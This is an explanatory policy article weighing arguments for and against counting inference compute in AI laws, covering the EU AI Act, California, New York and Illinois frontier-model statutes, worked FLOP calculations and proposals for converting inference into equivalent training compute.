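# Arguments against regulating AI systems by inference compute

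## What inference compute is and how laws count compute now

Inference compute is the computation that an AI model uses while it runs. A law that regulated AI systems by inference compute would require someone to report, test or limit what they do once that computation passed a set amount. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) already have laws that identify the most powerful AI models by the computation used to train them. Models have since become better at using extra inference compute to improve their answers, and some researchers want the law to count that as well. Opponents reply that such a rule would burden the people who run models instead of those who build them, require someone to monitor how people use AI, and catch heavy users with legitimate purposes. They also argue that training thresholds may still work.

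### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a recipe for multiplying and adding them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the model processes a large amount of data and adjusts its parameters in response. When training ends, the parameters stop changing. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

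Inference means running the model without changing its weights. The computer uses the weights to process the user's text and produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The organisation that trains a model is its developer, or "provider" in EU law. A deployer puts a model to use, often one it did not train. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then operate these open-weight models on owned or rented hardware.

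The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. It measures total operations, not operations per second, though the two are often confused. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's law, within a week would take about 53,000 of these chips. Real jobs run well below full speed, so the true number would be higher.

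### Spending more on an answer

A user can often get better results from a model, without changing its weights, by using more computation to run it. Researchers call this inference scaling. The model can write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Or the user can ask it the same question a hundred times and keep the best answer, chosen by majority vote or by a checker.

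Agents use compute in another way, through a program that calls the model in a loop. The program gives the model the result of each web search or software test, stores notes for it and calls it again, so one task may take hundreds of calls. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the time of use, Ansari (2026) attributes an agent's ability as much to this program as to the model. Ansari also notes that long reasoning and repeated sampling sometimes use as much compute as a small training run.

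"Inference compute" can mean the amount of computation a model uses for one answer or task, or the total it uses for all its users, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

### What a reply costs

To produce a token, the computer takes each weight in use, multiplies it by something and adds the result to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter:

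inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" is there because many large models send each token through only part of their weights. The rule also applies roughly to prompt tokens. It leaves out the compute used to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which is small for short texts but can become substantial for very long ones.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so a reply of 10,000 tokens, most of it reasoning, takes 2×10^15 FLOP. About five billion such replies add up to 10^25 FLOP. If the user has the model try each question a thousand times, each question takes 2×10^18 FLOP, and five million questions reach the same total.

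Training the same model takes more compute per token. For large models that use all their weights on every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 includes the same 2 FLOP for running the text forward through the network, plus about 4 for working backward to calculate how to adjust each weight. If our 100-billion-parameter model uses all its weights and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training comes to 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

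### Inference that happens during training

Training and inference overlap, because developers also run models in order to train them. A developer may have a model write millions of practice problems with solutions and then train on that text, called synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model generates each attempt token by token, as it would for a customer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists synthetic data and self-play (a model improving by playing or working against itself) among the techniques that blur the boundary between training and inference.

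A chip performs the same operations in both cases. What differs is where the output goes: to a user, or back into somebody's weights.

EU law counts much of this behind-the-scenes inference as training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, says that training computation includes activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as the first large training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). Under the Commission's guidelines, if a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. For the model above, a trillion tokens of private synthetic data would add 2×10^23 FLOP to its training compute, or 2% of the EU threshold, even if the provider discarded most of the text.

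A provider need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell from other public text. Compute for model evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults) doesn't count either, since this work diagnoses the model without improving it. Under the guidelines' wording, a provider that uses distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) counts the compute used to generate the private examples but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

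Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the first large training run, partly because later tuning usually took about 1% as much and, apart from one small robotics model, at most 14% in the cases they knew of. The EU and the American states all count the later stages too.

### The European Union's line at 10^25

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. A provider can contest this, but it must prove that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other criteria. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all.

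On the most natural reading, running the finished model for customers does not add to the total. Recital 111 counts compute only up to deployment, and Ansari, who compared the Act with other regimes in September 2026, found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. This is not explicit in the guidelines. Their general rule covers all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which on its own could include long reasoning during use, but everything they go on to include is part of making a model. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

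Training after release still counts, however, because the guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should keep tracking their compute after the model is on the market. Further training can therefore push a model over 10^25, whereas replying to customers adds nothing to the total, even after five billion replies.

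A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because providers plan their compute in advance, they may learn this before training starts. The Commission expects a compute estimate accurate to within 30%. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

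These duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, because the modification has to use more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. Compute used to run the model, however much it is, does not count toward that threshold.

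The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

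### The American line at 10^26

In the United States, the figure of 10^26 operations goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training a model with more compute than that had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming. The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners used them for. Heim and Koessler point out that such clusters can run models as well as train them, so this requirement probably came closer to covering inference than the other American rules did, though it measured capacity rather than use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

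*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses the same number, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Inference at deployment does not count, because running a model does not modify it. Generating attempts during reinforcement learning would seem to count, since the statute names that stage. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data counts, because the statute, unlike the EU's recital, does not mention it.

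The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this counting rule almost word for word. They also share California's two tiers. A developer of any frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A "large" frontier developer, one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of its own internal use of the models. The laws define catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

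The three laws differ mainly in dates and severity. The California penalty below comes from the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and the Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; risk plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
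| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

In all three states the 15 days or 72 hours shrink to 24 hours where an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

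These statutes require covered developers to manage how their models are used, but using a model does not bring a company under the law. For example, New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that under the New York law, firms that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. A cloud company could serve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to millions of customers and have no duties under these definitions, as long as it had not trained such a model itself.

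California's definitions may change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

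## The case for counting inference compute

Most people who want the law to count inference compute also want to keep compute thresholds. Thresholds are easy to apply, since a developer knows its FLOP count before anyone has tested the model, and only a few companies ever reach them. In late 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, people began to worry that dangerous models of this kind could stay below the thresholds. Even a defence of thresholds from that autumn, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, suggested that regulators could also consider "reinforcement learning, or even inference, compute".

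### One set of weights, many levels of ability

Legislators care about training compute only because it helps them estimate what a model can do and, from that, how much harm it could cause. The first estimate is reliable only if training determines most of a model's ability. Inference scaling makes it less reliable, because the same model can answer quickly or search for an hour for a better answer, and the FLOP count used in law is the same either way.

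This has become a problem only recently. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that earlier models gained little from extra inference. Reinforcement learning then made models much better at using it.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that training-compute thresholds no longer track capability, because a developer can combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference and get a system as capable as those above it. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. R1 was trained with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and 3.5% of the American one.

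R1 is good evidence that a training threshold can miss a model near the frontier, but weaker evidence that inference is the reason. o1 also reasons at length, so both sides of the comparison use extra inference, and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. DeepSeek may simply have trained more efficiently. Comparing models that reason at length with similar ones that don't would give stronger evidence. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a gain from reasoning equivalent to about ten times the training compute on some benchmarks. That would put R1 at the equivalent of 3.5×10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

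Goemans and colleagues give two more examples. Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers had it repeatedly merge its own candidate answers into better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The DeepSeek result shows that extra inference compute can close a gap between models, but a regulator could hardly single out a model for using twice as many tokens as a rival.

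Some theory also supports the idea that training and inference compute can substitute for each other. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models reasoning as a search for the right sequence of skills. In its simulations, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of either kind of compute, and different mixes of the two can give the same accuracy. The parameters are plausible round numbers, so the simulations mainly show that a simple model can reproduce the pattern in published results for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

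Safety tests have a related weakness, because results from a small inference budget may be a poor guide to what a model can do with a large one. According to a poster by Caparelli Piochi, small models that reason at length can outperform models fourteen times their size run at standard settings. This supports the concern behind an inference threshold, but the poster does not propose one. It recommends declared inference budgets, tests at several budgets and logs of the model's reasoning.

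### Agents add up

Caparelli Piochi points out that each of an agent's hundreds of calls can involve long reasoning, and imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. Tested alone at a standard budget, the model seems harmless. With tools for running code and searching the web, the agent can look for weaknesses in a system, test ideas, read about newly disclosed flaws and try again. A test of single calls would miss what the agent can do over the whole sequence.

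The poster adds that total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model, though this is true only over many tasks. If an agent calls the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section 300 times for one task, and each reply is 10,000 tokens long, it uses 6×10^17 FLOP. It would have to complete 15 million such tasks to match the 9×10^24 FLOP used in training.

### A weak model need not become the strongest

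One objection is that extra inference can improve a weak model only so far. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown software flaw. They answer that more people can cause serious harm as cheap and widely available systems improve, even if the best models stay ahead. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it is the strongest part of the case. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only has to reach the level of ability at which lawmakers would want it tested, not beat the best model in the world.

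Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that someone could use 100,000 times the normal inference on a small number of important problems without paying for it on everything else. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla, who finds that extra inference stops helping after a point, thinks the data weaken this worry slightly but that thresholds should still allow for such a jump in performance.

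Ord's position seems to have softened. In the earlier *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training thresholds. By October 2025, Ord said that it "complicates" their use but that regulators need not abandon them, since the most capable models would probably still use a lot of training compute.

### Converting inference into training compute

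A law that counts inference compute needs a way to combine it with training compute. Simply adding the two doesn't work for a single task. Even if the 100-billion-parameter model uses 1,000 times its usual compute on a reply, that is only 2×10^18 FLOP, which is negligible next to a training total of 9×10^24 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend converting inference compute instead. Their baseline is the inference compute per request of a model whose developer balanced its size and training data to get the most from a given amount of training compute. In such models, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, and the compute needed to run the model grows with the number of parameters. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put the baseline at about 10^11 FLOP, although that is closer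 to the compute needed for one token than for a whole reply.

They then estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline inference compute is equivalent to using about 100 times as much training compute, and that most abilities stop improving after that. Mathematics and programming keep improving for longer, and they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the baseline is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. If the equivalent training compute passes the threshold, the law would treat the model as if its developer had used that much compute to train it.

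For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times its baseline, the calculation is:

inference above baseline = 10^14 / 10^11 = 1,000 times

equivalent increase in training compute ≈ 100 times

compute that counts ≈ 10^24 × 100 = 10^26 FLOP

The model now counts as 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold and exactly at the American one, which applies only above 10^26. If it were run at its baseline, it would count as 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

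In its example, the paper describes an increase in inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The intended figure is probably 10^14, which the paper uses earlier to illustrate the same three-order-of-magnitude increase. The error hardly affects the paper's answer of 10^26, since most abilities have levelled off by then.

A bigger difficulty is that the exchange rate depends on the task, as the authors acknowledge. At 100,000 times its baseline, this model would count as about 10^26 FLOP when it writes essays and 10^27 when it writes code. A law for general-purpose models would have to choose one rate or track what people use each model for.

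Pistillo and Villalobos raise two doubts of their own, one of them about cost. Heavy inference makes every request more expensive, so developers may have little reason to replace training with it, and the problem may be smaller than it looks. This is a good point about services with millions of customers, but it applies less to the few important tasks Ord has in mind. For example, the 2×10^18 FLOP reply above takes the equivalent of less than two hours on one A100 chip at full speed.

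Their other doubt is about how many models regulators would have to watch. If heavy inference on code is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10,000, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could count as 10^26. At the end of 2024, only about 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 FLOP in training. Hundreds had passed 10^23, and still more 10^22.

Ord mentions an alternative that avoids measuring inference. The law could keep its threshold at 10^26 and add a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to make use of heavy inference. Ord warns that this would make the law more complex and the threshold less clear. It might also amount to lowering the threshold for nearly everyone, because training models to reason at length has become common.

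### Four things a law could count

The conversion rule applies to the compute behind a single request. A law could instead add up all the inference compute used by a user, a model or a company, and these amounts are very different. Suppose each of 10,000 customers gives the 100-billion-parameter model 1,000 agent tasks a day, and the company runs five such models.

| What the law counts | Hypothetical case | Inference compute |
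| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each | 6×10^17 FLOP |
| One user | 1,000 tasks a day for a year | 2×10^23 FLOP |
| One deployed model | 10,000 such users for a year | 2×10^27 FLOP |
| One company | Five such models for a year | 10^28 FLOP |

An inference threshold of, say, 10^26 FLOP means little until someone specifies which compute to add up and, unless the total is for a single task, over what period.

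**A limit per task** fits the core argument best, because the compute spent on a problem is what helps the model solve it. The conversion rule is one version. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much stricter one in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). His proposal aims to prevent superintelligence, not to decide which developers must file reports. He would ban any output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce and any system running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the speed of about 320,000 A100s.

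The 10^27 figure includes training, because Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the compute behind an output as every computation that could have changed it, including the model's training and any work by other models that fed into it. The count stops where a human made a significant change to the input. For the 100-billion-parameter model, this total would leave room for over a billion agent tasks' worth of inference on a single answer. In practice, the total would mostly limit training, and the speed limit would be the main constraint on inference.

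Such a broad definition does address the real problem of deciding where a task begins and ends. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls counting inference "a natural approach" but not enough for advanced agents. Several organisations may run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, and one agent may store a partial result that another picks up later. Aguirre's definition would include the earlier work if someone could trace it.

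**A total per user** counts all the inference compute a customer uses over some period, whether on one enormous problem or a million small ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) suggests a similar scheme, in which cloud companies would watch for customers whose inference compute exceeded the compute used to train the model. They would report these customers to regulators, except those who had authorisation or were trusted parties. Regulators could then investigate what the customer was doing. Caputo admits that this is more intrusive than checking for large training runs, and that it might fail if dangerous uses do not need unusual amounts of compute.

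For a model that uses all its parameters, training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so a customer would reach Caputo's trigger after processing about three times as many tokens as the developer did in training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion, and it is a little odd that this figure doesn't depend on the model's size. The customer in the table would need about 40 years to process that many. A legislator could set a lower threshold, and the raw data exist, since Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record tokens for each request and can link requests to an account.

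**A total per deployed model** adds up the inference that a model performs for all its users. Caputo also raises the option of counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model towards the threshold. The model in the table started just below the EU's threshold and would cross it about four hours after launch at full traffic, while an identical model with few users might never cross it.

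This makes the total a poor measure of ability but a reasonable measure of how widely people use a model. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, observe that inference compute tracks how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A report for the JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes measuring a model's "reach" as one criterion for systemic risk, because a bias in a very popular model can affect many people even if the model is far from the frontier. But the report defines reach as the number of people who interact with the model directly, which is easier to interpret than FLOP.

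**A total per company** includes all the models that an organisation runs for its customers and for itself, so it would cover internal uses, such as research agents, that a count of customers' requests would miss. The nearest precedent is the rule for computing clusters in President Biden's revoked executive order. Caputo notes that the rule's threshold was a capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. Heim and colleagues likewise suggest looking at the hardware available to each cloud customer, since few customers have enough to train a frontier model.

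Capacity is easier to check than usage, but it is an even weaker indicator of what any one system can do. A company could reach 10^28 FLOP by answering trillions of easy questions or by running far fewer, very long searches.

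## The case for regulating models, not how they are used

One can accept that extra inference makes models more capable and still want the law to count only training compute. On this view, a threshold only has to identify, early and with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look. Training compute does that well enough, even if it doesn't measure danger. Counting inference would make the threshold harder to apply and could bring hospitals, software firms and universities under rules that legislators wrote for a handful of AI companies.

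### What a first filter needs

According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with a model's loss (roughly, its error at predicting text), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because these correlations are loose, and they would use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get the regulator's attention and a set of safety tests. The test results, rather than the amount of training compute, would determine which safeguards it needs.

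A filter of this kind should track risk, be easy to measure, be measurable before release, be hard to evade, allow outsiders to check it, and spare small companies. Heim and Koessler drew up these criteria to defend training compute as a threshold, but the same criteria can be used to test any threshold.

An inference threshold does best on risk, at least if it counts the compute spent on a single task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* concludes that, because training and inference compute can replace each other, it is prudent to include inference in any measure of performance. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gives a rule of thumb for combining them:

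effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times its usual inference, the formula gives 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6×10^26 FLOP. Ord warns against relying on the formula, because extra inference helps with some tasks much more than others. It especially helps with tasks that have objectively checkable answers and tasks that would take a person a long time.

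A training compute threshold looks easier to evade now than it did when Heim and Koessler wrote. They argued that a developer could hardly evade one, since a model trained with less compute would be less capable and therefore less risky. OpenAI released o1 soon afterwards, and a developer can now make up some of the lost capability by using more compute at inference.

Training compute meets the other requirements better than inference compute does. The European Commission chose it to define general-purpose models partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Inference compute has no single total until a legislator chooses what to add up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that a threshold may stall in practice if the people involved can't agree on how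 to measure it.

Timing is the greatest weakness of an inference threshold. Developers plan their training compute in advance, so they can secure the weights and prepare safety tests before a large training run begins. But nobody knows until after release how much inference people will use on their hardest problems. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, it makes little sense to impose rules on how a developer handles its training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules apply. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

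Outsiders can check training compute without intruding much. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the data or the model's design. It could estimate a customer's total inference compute in the same way. But to enforce a limit per task, someone would have to work out which requests belong to the same task, which means looking more closely at what people are doing.

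The last requirement is about money. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, at about $70 million, so any company that crosses it can probably afford to comply with the law. Suppose someone else has trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, and an ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP. By Ord's rule of thumb, a user who uses 1,000 times as much compute on one reply makes the model equivalent to one trained with about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold. That reply takes 10^17 FLOP, which costs seven cents at Heim and Koessler's price. Chips that generate text usually run well below full speed, so the real cost might be a dollar or more, but almost anyone could pay that.

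A rule based on a company's total yearly inference compute would spare small users, since 10^28 FLOP of inference costs about $7 billion at the same price. But that total is a poor guide to what any one system can do, so the rule would reduce costs but target risk less accurately.

Heim and Koessler do suggest combining training compute with the number of users, to catch the most popular models. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. But Heim and Koessler would not make the number of users the first filter, because nobody knows it before a model is released.

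### Dangerous objects and dangerous uses

Ord made a more basic objection in the February 2025 paper, writing that the current framework "aims to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If the threshold included inference, whether the law applied would depend on how someone used the model as well as on the model itself. Ord thought this would be a different and more difficult kind of rule.

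Car law regulates both cars and how people drive them. An authority approves each type of car once, before the manufacturer sells it, while a speed limit applies to every driver on every trip and needs police to enforce it. A training compute threshold is like the approval, and an inference compute threshold is like the speed limit. Under an inference threshold, two people could run copies of the same model and only one of them would have legal duties. That person might have none the next day, after switching to a shorter search.

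This argument isn't conclusive, since the law regulates many dangerous uses. Heim and Koessler say that discrimination in hiring or education calls for rules on the application, and that most requirements in a full framework for AI should not depend on compute. But those rules depend on what someone uses the system for, which an inference threshold would ignore because it measures only the quantity of use. A hospital that ran a diagnostic tool 100 times on the same scan to catch mistakes would move closer to the threshold, while a fraudster who sent short scam messages would not.

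The distinction between objects and uses is also weak in one respect, because how much a model improves with extra inference is a property of the model. A developer can measure this before release by testing the model at several inference budgets. A law could therefore regulate models rather than their uses and still take inference into account. Ord seems to have moved in this direction. When discussing thresholds in an October 2025 report, Ord drops the contrast between objects and uses and asks regulators to make sure that risk assessments allow for inference scaling.

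The objection that remains in October is that the two-tier threshold from the previous section, which applies a lower line of perhaps 10^24 FLOP to models trained to make use of heavy inference, would add complexity. Ord says that this would "blur the clear demarcation lines that make current frameworks effective". A regulator would have to decide how much reinforcement learning brings a model under the lower line, whether training by someone else counts, and how to treat models that improve with repeated sampling although nobody trained them for it. Today a developer that has trained a model with 2×10^24 FLOP can tell from that number alone that the EU does not presume the model to pose systemic risk.

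This is a drawback, but a smaller one than Ord's first objection implied. The current boundaries are already a little unclear, since the Commission can designate models below 10^25 and the rules on synthetic data require some interpretation. If enough dangerous models fell below the threshold, a legislator could reasonably accept more complexity to catch them.

### Who would carry the burden

One organisation usually controls a training run, but Ansari notes that during inference the developer, the organisation serving the model and the user are often three different parties. If a law required whoever ran a task above a set amount of compute to test the system for dangerous abilities and report to a regulator, the result would depend on who was running the model.

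| | Company serving its own model | Hospital or software firm building on an API | University running an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the inference budget? | The company, though customers can send repeated requests | The firm sets the number of calls; the developer limits each call | The university |
| Who could know that a task crossed the line? | The company, if the task is one request | Neither party without the other's figures | Only the university |
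| Who could run the safety tests? | The company | Mainly the developer | The university, if it has the experts |
| Who would owe the duty? | The company | The hospital or firm | The university |

A company that serves its own model would notice little difference. It decides how long the model may reason, its servers count the tokens, and if it is a leading developer, it already employs people who test for dangerous abilities. The main thing it can't see is what the customer's own software does. If a customer asks the same question 1,000 times and keeps the best answer, the company receives 1,000 ordinary requests and may not know they are related.

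The hospital or software firm reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets its program send requests to the developer's servers. The firm writes the loop that turns the model into an agent, so it knows that a task took 300 calls and 3 million tokens. It usually doesn't know the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models tend to keep secret. The task takes 1.2×10^17 FLOP if the model has 20 billion active parameters and 3×10^18, or 25 times as much, if it has 500 billion. The EU expects estimates of training compute to be accurate within 30%. The developer could calculate the task's compute, but only if the firm told it which calls made up the task.

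Testing would be harder still. A hospital can check whether its tool misses tumours, but it probably employs no one who can check whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the same difficulty for firms that adapt other companies' models. These firms may know little about how the developer built the model, may damage its safeguards without noticing, and may be unable to repair them if they have only API access.

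The university is in some ways better placed. It knows the model's size because the weights are public, and it can examine or retrain the model. Williams and colleagues think access to the weights can make risks easier to find and reduce. But the university has nobody to share the work with. The developer may be in another country and not know that the university is using its model. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers of open models often can't observe how people use them. The university could also easily cross the line by accident, because the seven-cent reply above takes one A100 chip about five minutes at full speed.

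Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that rules based on training compute work well for organisations that train the most advanced models but give regulators fewer ways to influence people who run downloaded weights on their own hardware. An inference threshold would apply to those people, but they would have to report themselves. Gomes also expects restrictions on access to push activity to places where regulators can see less of it. The evidence for this comes largely from export controls on chips, which led to smuggling, so it is only suggestive for a rule that requires universities to file reports.

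### What it would cost

Regulating how models are used would greatly increase the number of regulated parties. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers adapt models, rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Those figures are three years old and cover a single cloud service. Only about 20 models appeared to have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2024.

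Williams and colleagues expect compliance costs to burden start-ups and other small firms most. Some might leave the market or never enter it. Others might ignore the law because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect to be caught. The regulator would also have more firms to watch. If thousands of firms had to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose, there might be too few experts to write them all well.

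Heim and Koessler have a similar worry about measuring the compute used for fine-tuning, which happens far less often than running a model. They want to leave fine-tuning out of the compute count partly because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring every version again would be "extremely burdensome".

These arguments rely on how regulation tends to affect small firms and don't measure what an inference rule would cost. A short automatic report would be much cheaper than a safety case, and Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger light duties would allow such a report.

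Williams and colleagues don't want to exempt everyone downstream either. Their term "downstream developers" covers firms that build agents around a model or fine-tune it, but not organisations that use a model unchanged. They cite research in which most improvements to finished models were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. They recommend that governments start with guidance for everyone and rules for the original developers, then be ready to impose targeted duties on downstream developers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

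### How EU law divides the duties

The AI Act already divides responsibility along this chain. The provider of a general-purpose model has duties because of what it built. It must document the model for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must do much more if the model poses systemic risk.

A firm that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the firm does not know that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with high-impact capabilities and 3.3×10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission expects few firms to exceed the cutoff now and more to do so later.

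According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a modifier that becomes the new provider has to document only the compute and data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all of the systemic-risk duties.

Even with a threshold this high, compute can be a poor measure of the risks that arise downstream. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The modification was dangerous and used almost no compute. An inference threshold would miss it too, unless whoever modified the model then ran it heavily.

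Organisations that only use AI have duties that depend on what they use it for. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists what the AI Act requires of deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in employment, education and credit. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

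Most of these duties have not taken effect. The National Law Review reports that an amending law the EU passed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The law did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The Act does not address inference, so it is unclear whether running a system with 1,000 times its normal compute could count as a substantial modification.

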